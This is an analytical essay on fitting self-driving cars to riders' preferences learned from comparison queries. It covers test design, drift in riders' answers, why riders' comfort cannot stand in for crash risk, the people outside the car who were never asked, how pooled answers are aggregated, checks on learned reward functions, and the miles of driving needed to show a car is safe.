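The result of a comparison test depends on what people are asked and how ties are counted. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuned a network to match recordings of aggressive driving. Five professional annotators then compared its plans with the original network's in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which. They judged the new plans better or equal 75% of the time. But both networks would score 75% on this measure if half the judgements were ties and the rest split evenly. The annotators were also asked which plan looked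 more aggressive, not which they would rather ride through, and the scenes were chosen because the original network had missed that style.

Tests in real cars are still rare. According to Yang and colleagues, most academic groups lack the vehicles, safety drivers and permits, and the few published tests are hard to compare because they use different cars, sensors and roads.

### New situations and a repeat some weeks later

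To test whether a preference carries over to new situations, engineers should leave whole types of scene out of the learning, such as every roundabout or every ride in the rain, and use them for testing. Extra pairs of rides on a dry motorway don't show this if the system learned from similar rides. The results for new drivers in *Drive My Way* don't show it either, because the types of scenario were familiar. The car can use its default style in a new type of scene until the learned style has passed a test there.

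A few weeks later, the rider answers the same 20 pairs again and repeats the blind rides. Someone who picks their favourite 82% of the time would give the same answer to about 14 of the 20 pairs even if their taste hadn't changed. If only 10 answers match, something has probably changed, because there would be 10 or fewer matches only about 5% of the time if nothing had. If nine of the ten changed answers favour the faster ride, the rider has probably become more comfortable with speed.

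| Test result | What it points to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor predictions, although the rider repeats their own answers reliably | A missing feature or a wrong response model | Ask for reasons and review the features |
| Poor predictions, and the rider often contradicts themselves | Unclear clips or tired answers | Improve the display and stay close to the default |
| Good predictions, but the rider prefers an alternative to the planner's choice | The planner looks too short a time ahead, or its rides differ from those in the questions | Inspect the candidates and ask about similar rides |
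| The learned style wins on a screen but loses to the default in the car | The rider couldn't perceive something on the screen, such as hard braking | Repeat some pairs in the car |
| The learned and random styles tie, and both beat the default | The default is poor | Improve it for everyone |
| All three styles tie | The differences are too small to notice or don't matter to the rider | Keep the default |
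| The style works on motorways but not in town | The rider's weights, or the meaning of the slider, depend on the setting | Learn that setting separately |
| Answers change in one direction after some weeks | The rider's taste or trust has changed | Give recent answers more influence |
| Answers change in no clear direction | The first answers were unreliable | Move back towards the default |

### Keeping the preference up to date

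Riders need a way to correct the car between tests, and a passenger without pedals could use buttons such as "more space" and "less braking". Each correction should have a limited effect. Suppose a rider prefers a headway of 1.8 seconds, or 50 metres at 100 km/h, and presses "closer" five times on one bad journey. If the headway can change by at most 0.1 seconds per journey, it falls to 1.7 seconds, or about 47 metres. Ten such journeys would still remove a full second, so the company also needs to limit the total change since the last blind test. The minimum headway in the safety rules applies throughout.

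The car should log each change with its date, the old and new settings, the rider's action and the software version. The version matters because the same weights can produce a different ride after a planner update, and a slider setting of 0.3 can mean something else after engineers retrain the network. Repeating a short version of the blind test would reveal such differences. Riders should also be able to return to the last style they approved or to the default, and people who share a car need separate profiles.

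Takeovers by supervising drivers are another source of updates, but drivers take over for different reasons. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the car's plans from the six seconds before a takeover as bad examples and trains on the human driving that follows, allowing for its imperfections. This may improve a whole fleet's driving, but a personal profile has to leave out takeovers caused by hazards. Li and colleagues sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used only those related to style to find their training scenes. A company could sort each rider's takeovers the same way and send those caused by hazards to its safety engineers. It could use those related to style only for that rider's profile, so that one nervous driver doesn't make everyone's car more timid.

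Yang and colleagues note that researchers still mostly use such data as a fixed set for a single round of training. They call for a loop in which engineers turn failures into new training data and test the updated network on the same kinds of difficult cases. For a personal style, those cases should include rides the rider has rejected.

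## What riders' answers cannot establish about safety

A session of 20 comparison queries, each with two 10-second clips, shows the rider 400 seconds of driving, or about 3.3 miles at 30 mph. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the United States had 36,297 fatal crashes that year over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, or one for every 91 million miles. If the clips were ordinary traffic, a company would need to run about 27 million sessions to expect one fatal crash in them. Police recorded a crash of any kind about every 533,000 miles, which is equivalent to about 160,000 sessions.

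Roads have become safer since then. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives NHTSA's rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 for 2024. If the number of deaths per fatal crash hasn't changed, there is now one fatal crash every 106 million miles, or about 32 million sessions.

Running more sessions wouldn't solve the problem, because the clips aren't a sample of traffic. Someone designed the scenes, and a program then picked the ones where the answers would reveal most about the rider's preferences. If a car cuts in during five of the 20 questions, that is because responses to cut-ins help distinguish cautious riders from hurried ones.

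Staged near-crashes are useful for learning riders' attitudes, since few riders would meet one in an hour of real driving, but they don't show how often near misses happen. Suppose a rider's answers imply that a short following distance adds half a point per mile to a ride's score and that one frightening near miss subtracts 30 points. The short distance then suits this rider only if near misses happen less than once every 60 miles. The answers provide that threshold, but the actual rate depends on the roads, the weather and other drivers, and engineers have to get it from recorded traffic. They also need to know how many near misses end in a crash, which can't be learned from how frightening riders find them.

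### Feeling safe and being safe

A rider can say which gap feels right, but not what crash risk it carries. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who are afraid because their driver brakes later than they would. For a moment, they don't know that the driver has seen the hazard and will stop safely. Their answers to a comparison query would correctly show that they dislike late braking, but not that it had made a crash more likely.

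People can also miss danger. Viewers in He and colleagues' study judged risk by following distance and almost ignored how hard the car ahead braked. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the second driver reacts in half a second and can brake at up to 7 m/s². The second car has plenty of room if the first brakes at 4 m/s², but hits it at a relative speed of about 24 km/h if the first brakes at 8 m/s². Distance does matter, so the viewers' impressions contain some information about risk, but how hard the car ahead brakes can decide whether there is a collision.

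In a real car, too, how far the car strayed over the line explained none of the variation in how safe Wei and colleagues' drivers felt. People also prefer lower speeds as passengers than as drivers, and physics can't explain this difference because a crash is the same from either seat.

None of this research compared riders' feelings with actual crash rates. How far a car strays over a line and how hard it brakes are only indirect measures of risk. Straying 20 centimetres, for example, is harmless on an empty road. The evidence doesn't show how wrong riders are about crash risk. It does show that greater comfort isn't evidence of lower risk, so the two need separate measurements.

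### Situations that no question covered

Suppose a program scores rides on two features, the seconds saved and the clearance from other road users in metres. It has two candidate sets of weights. Both give 1 point per second, but the first gives 2 points per metre and the second gives 6. The rider has answered three questions, each comparing a ride with a faster one that leaves less room.

| Situation | Seconds saved by the faster ride | Clearance given up (m) | Faster minus slower, 2 points per metre | Faster minus slower, 6 points per metre |
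|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: rider picks faster | 10 | 1 | +8 | +4 |
| Question 2: rider picks slower | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | −8 |
| Question 3: rider picks faster | 12 | 1.5 | +9 | +3 |
| On the road: passing a cyclist | 6 | 1.5 | **+3** | **−3** |

Both sets of weights fit every answer. If the program started with equal probabilities for the two sets and $\beta = 1$, it now assigns 48% to the first and 52% to the second. Yet one makes the car squeeze past the cyclist and the other makes it wait.

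Active querying can fix this if the pool contains a pair with a similar trade-off, because that pair would be an obvious next question. A harder problem arises when the formula is wrong outside the range of the questions. Suppose the program has settled on 5 points per metre, and every ride it showed left at least 1.5 metres of clearance. On a narrow street, waiting and leaving a pedestrian 2 metres scores 10. Passing at 0.5 metres saves 10 seconds and scores 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, so the car passes.

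The rider's own scores might match that formula down to 1 metre but drop by an extra 40 points for each metre below it. For this rider, passing scores 12.5 − 20 = −7.5. The two formulas give identical predictions for every question in the pool, so a thousand more answers wouldn't separate them. Those answers would only make the program's estimate of 5 points more certain. Showing closer passes would help in this case, but engineers can't show every kind of scene a car might meet. Missing features and a wrong response model cause similar errors.

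### People who were not asked

The pedestrian on the narrow street has more at stake than the rider in how much room the car leaves. Of the 39,254 people who died in US traffic crashes in 2024, 38% were outside a vehicle (counting motorcyclists), and 7,080 were pedestrians. With heavy vehicles, an even larger share of the danger falls on people outside them. NHTSA counted 5,340 deaths in crashes involving large trucks, and 920 of those killed were in the trucks. A truck company that asked its own drivers how they wanted to be driven would hear from the group that accounts for only 17% of those deaths.

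A car can move risk from one person to another without breaking a rule. Suppose it drives between a lorry and a cyclist with legal room on both sides. Moving half a metre away from the lorry brings it half a metre closer to the cyclist. Most passengers would find the lorry more alarming, so a car that learned from their answers would drive closer to the cyclist.

Knox and colleagues say a reward function for driving should reflect the interests of various groups, including passengers, the companies involved and regulators, but also nearby cyclists, pedestrians and residents. They suggest expressing everyone's gains and losses in money, so that engineers can add them up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation already prices small changes in the risk of death using its value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

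At the 2024 death rate, this comes to about 14 cents per mile. A driving style that raised the rate by a tenth would cost another 1.4 cents per mile, and a hurried rider might reasonably say the time saved is worth more. But if everyone in the United States drove that way, about 3,900 more people would die each year. The figure of a tenth is also invented, and the calculation is useless without a real estimate of how much the style changes the death rate, which the rider can't supply.

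People's views on whom a car should protect depend partly on whether they are thinking as citizens or as customers. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about a car that could save ten pedestrians by sacrificing its one passenger. About three-quarters thought the sacrifice was the more moral choice. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred a car that protects its passengers for themselves. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to make such sacrifices.

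Later researchers have questioned how much such results depend on the questions asked. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment, made people choose who should die in a crash. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option to treat the people equally, most participants chose it. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) found that people's moral judgements and their willingness to buy a self-driving car changed when they could consider the scene from the positions of both the passenger and the pedestrian. The dilemmas are also unrealistic because they specify exactly who will die, which no car can predict with certainty.

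A comparison query asks people what they prefer as riders, so they are likely to answer as customers. Helou and colleagues ask about reasonable driving, which is likely to draw answers closer to those people would give as citizens. The size of the conflict between the two is uncertain, but a company could show the same people the same close pass twice, once from the passenger seat and once from the kerb, and count how many change their minds. This would measure the conflict in ordinary driving, where it matters far more often than in a choice between one death and ten. It still wouldn't replace asking the people who walk and cycle on the streets where the cars drive.

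### What happens when a company pools the answers

Asking more people doesn't automatically protect a minority. Many programs fit one reward function to everyone's answers, as a company might to set the default style for new customers. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, restate a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues about what this does. With unlimited answers, the learned function ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each option in the set:

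$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. Ties count as half, so $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The theorem assumes that each person always picks the option they like better and that the function can give every option its own score.

Suppose 80 of 100 riders rank a brisk ride first, a steady one second and a gentle one last. The other 20 find the brisk ride frightening and rank the steady ride first, the gentle one second and the brisk one last.

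| Ride | Share preferring it to brisk | Share preferring it to steady | Share preferring it to gentle | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.70** |
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Gentle | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The brisk ride wins by the same margin whether the 20 riders only mildly dislike it or would refuse ever to get into the car again, because the Borda count uses only the order of people's preferences. Suppose the steady ride would be 1 point worse for each of the 80 riders and 50 points better for each of the other 20. It would then be better by 920 points in total, but the brisk ride would still win.

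The result also depends on which rides the company includes. If the split is 55 to 45 and the company compares only brisk and steady, brisk wins. If it adds the gentle ride, steady gets a Borda count of 0.65 and brisk gets 0.53, so steady wins even though no rider's preferences have changed. Whoever chooses the clips can therefore change the default without meaning to.

A group that gives enough of the answers can determine the whole ranking. Lin and Brown prove that this happens once its share exceeds

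$$\frac{n-1}{N+n}$$

$N$ is the smallest number of rides that the dominant group ranks between any two rides that the groups order differently. In the example, $n$ is 3 and $N$ is 0, so two-thirds of the answers are enough. The formula counts answers rather than people, so a few enthusiastic customers who answer hundreds of questions can outweigh many who answer only ten each. Keeping a separate set of weights for each rider avoids much of this problem, but choosing a default still requires some way to give strong objections more influence. For example, the company could reject any default that more than a few percent of riders find frightening.

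### Whether a crowd agrees about safety

Lin and Brown also make the most optimistic case for pooling. People want different things, they argue, but nearly everyone wants to avoid danger, so a program might recover this shared element from a crowd's answers without anyone writing down what is safe. They split each person's reward into two parts:

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

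$s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $z$ is the person. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero for any other. If a clip has $L$ steps and taste adds or subtracts at most $M$ points per step, two clips can differ by at most $2LM$ points in taste. If $K$ is larger than that, everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. For 20 steps with at most 1 point per step, $K$ has to exceed 40. Given unlimited answers, the pooled reward function then also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one.

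Adding that pooled function to the reward for a new task works badly, because the function contains the majority's tastes as well as the shared penalty. Lin and Brown's program instead learns a range of behaviours that match different people's preferences. For a new task, it learns to switch between these behaviours and is rewarded only for doing the task. Lin and Brown define danger as a property of single actions, so if each behaviour is safe, the combination should be too.

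The tests used six simulated tasks. In three of them, a ball had to move around while avoiding hazards or staying inside boundaries. In the other three, simulated walking and swimming robots had to keep to a speed limit. The table gives averages, scaled so that a program given the true safety penalty has a score of 1 and a program that ignored safety has a violation level of 1.

| Method | Task score | Safety violations |
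|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds the pooled reward function, with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switches between learned behaviours (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Knows the true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, performance barely dropped with the switching method but dropped much more with the method that adds the pooled function. This is good evidence that the switching method can extract a shared penalty when there is one. Results varied around the averages, though, and on the task of reaching a target among hazards, one version still committed 17% as many violations as the program that ignored safety.

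None of the tests involved road driving, and no people answered questions about these tasks. Instead, the researchers generated the answers from programmed rewards that already contained the safety penalty. A second, much simpler test involved choosing between safe and harmful text responses. The paper mentions driving as a reason for the research, so it is still unknown whether real riders' answers contain a safety element that can be recovered.

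Earlier driving experiments suggest that agreement would be weaker than the theory requires, since some participants chose rides that hit a car or a cyclist, most of them probably by mistake. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the simulated answers at random, safety got worse, and they warn that real crowds may not agree. Mistakes that everyone makes are more troubling than random ones. If nobody watching on a screen notices how hard a car is braking, the crowd will agree and the program will learn the wrong boundary between safe and unsafe. The method could still help find hazards that engineers forgot to write a rule about, as long as a safety team checks what it finds.

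### Checks on a learned reward function

Engineers can catch some of these faults before the car drives. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions, mainly handwritten ones, and say the checks can also partly evaluate learned ones. The third check measures how much crash risk the function would allow.

Take a trip that can end in three ways, from worst to best: a crash halfway, staying parked, and arriving safely. With $G$ for the score of each outcome, there is some chance $p$ of arriving at which the function is indifferent between setting off and staying parked:

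$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The distance driven per crash at that point is then

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of the trip}$$

Suppose a learned function gives 20 points for completing a 10 km trip, nothing for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash. The points from 50 completed trips then offset one crash. If the crash comes halfway through the next trip, a car that crashes every 505 km scores as well as one that stays parked. US police recorded about one crash for every 858,000 km of driving in 2024. The penalty would have to be about 1.7 million points for parking to score higher than driving in any car that crashes more often than that.

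The rider's answers can't establish how large the crash penalty should be. Under the logistic model with $\beta$ at 1, a rider rejects a crash more than 99.99% of the time once it scores 10 points worse than the alternative. The model therefore predicts the same answers whether the penalty is 1,000 or 1.7 million, and the program's starting assumptions about the weights determine which one it learns. Engineers could ask about gambles, such as a ride with a one in 100,000 chance of crashing, but few people can reliably judge such odds. The acceptable risk has to come from crash data and a public decision about how safe the car should be.

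Knox and colleagues could apply this check to nine published functions, one of which came from a racing game and shouldn't have to meet road standards. Even the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. A lenient penalty for crashing can help a program that is learning to drive from scratch, because a harsh one may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value.

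The table applies all eight checks to a function learned from a rider. A function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a habit instead of an outcome | See whether a lane-centre feature stops the car from moving over for someone at the kerb |
| Wrong order of preference | Score a ride that crashes against staying parked, and a very close pass against waiting |
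| Too much tolerance of risk | Calculate the distance per crash at which driving scores the same as staying parked |
| Loopholes | When the planner does something odd, edit only that part out of the trajectory and see whether the score falls |
| Missing features | List everyone the ride affects and find a feature that covers each of them |
| Redundant features | See whether two features penalise the same close pass |
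| Tuning by trial and error | If someone adjusted the weights until the test rides looked right, try the car in scenes they didn't use |
| Incomplete description | Record the feature formulas, their scales, the response model and the length of the clips |

Trial and error is the hardest habit to avoid. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their functions had used it. Designers who work this way risk fitting the weights to the scenes they watched. Changing the function is reasonable when a test ride changes what the designers think they should measure.

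The checks also take a lot of manual work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that in a domain as complex as driving, it is impractical to check by hand whether a function encourages unwanted behaviour. It found no other comprehensive way to validate reward functions, but suggests that programs which generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic validation. For a rider's weights, such a program could search for the scene in which the car's highest-scoring trajectory comes closest to hitting someone. The eight checks should catch a function that prefers crashing to staying parked before it is used in a simulator, but a function that passes them all may still be wrong.

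### Rules, caution and independent tests

Riders' preferences can raise the overall crash rate even if hard constraints remove the dangerous rides first. Constraints stop a rider's weights from making the car choose a collision or an illegal overtake, but they apply to only one trajectory at a time. Suppose the rules allow any headway of at least 1 second, and cars have 1 crash per million miles at 2 seconds and 1.6 at 1 second. If half the riders choose 1 second and the rest choose 2, the fleet's crash rate is 30% higher than if everyone chose 2, even though every trajectory is permitted. These rates are invented, but the company needs the real ones to set the minimum headway.

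Another possible reply is that the car can be cautious when it is uncertain. In the cyclist example, the two sets of weights disagree, so the car could wait or return to its default style. This is a sensible use of the posterior, and this rider would lose at most 3 points. It fails on the narrow street, though, because the posterior left no doubt about the 5 points per metre and did not include the other formula. The car also needs a way to detect scenes unlike any in the questions, for instance by comparing their feature values with the range that the rider saw. And the posterior measures uncertainty about what the rider likes, not about what the cyclist will do, so it could show clearly that the rider wants to pass even when the cyclist might be about to swerve.

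Independent safety testing deals most directly with the missing facts, but it takes an enormous amount of driving. If a car has a true rate of one fatal crash per $m$ miles, its chance of driving $d$ miles without one is about $e^{-d/m}$. To show with 95% confidence that it does better than one per 91 million miles, a company needs

$$d = -\ln(0.05) \times 91 \text{ million} \approx 272 \text{ million miles}$$

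without a single fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take almost five and a half years, and any important change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. For crashes of any severity that police would record, the same calculation gives 1.6 million miles, or less than two weeks. Minor crashes are therefore a more practical measure, although a style that reduces them won't necessarily reduce deaths.

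Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead. Drunk driving accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024, so an average that includes drunk drivers is a low standard for a self-driving car. The national figures also combine rural roads, motorways and city streets, and they count a collision between two cars as one crash. A company that counts every crash its own cars are in therefore needs a different baseline. Knox and colleagues are wary of judging safety by the miles a test car drives between takeovers by its safety driver, a figure California requires companies to report. A nervous safety driver who intervenes early lowers this figure but may prevent crashes.

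Scenario tests can fill part of the gap, and here staged near-crashes are useful again. Engineers can estimate a style's crash rate by adding up the dangerous situations it might meet:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_i (\text{how often situation } i \text{ occurs per mile}) \times (\text{chance that the style crashes in it})$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 50 miles. If a driving style with a long headway crashes in one of 100,000 such cut-ins, it has one cut-in crash every 5 million miles. If a style with a short headway crashes in one of 40,000, it has one every 2 million miles. The cut-in rate comes from recorded traffic, and the crash rates per cut-in come from simulations that engineers have checked against track tests. The estimate leaves out any situation nobody listed, so the company still has to watch what happens on the road.

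No company could repeat all this for every rider. It can instead test the whole range of styles that riders' answers can produce, including the extremes and combinations such as a short headway with late braking. If a style fails, the company should narrow the range for everyone, including riders who already chose that style and like it.
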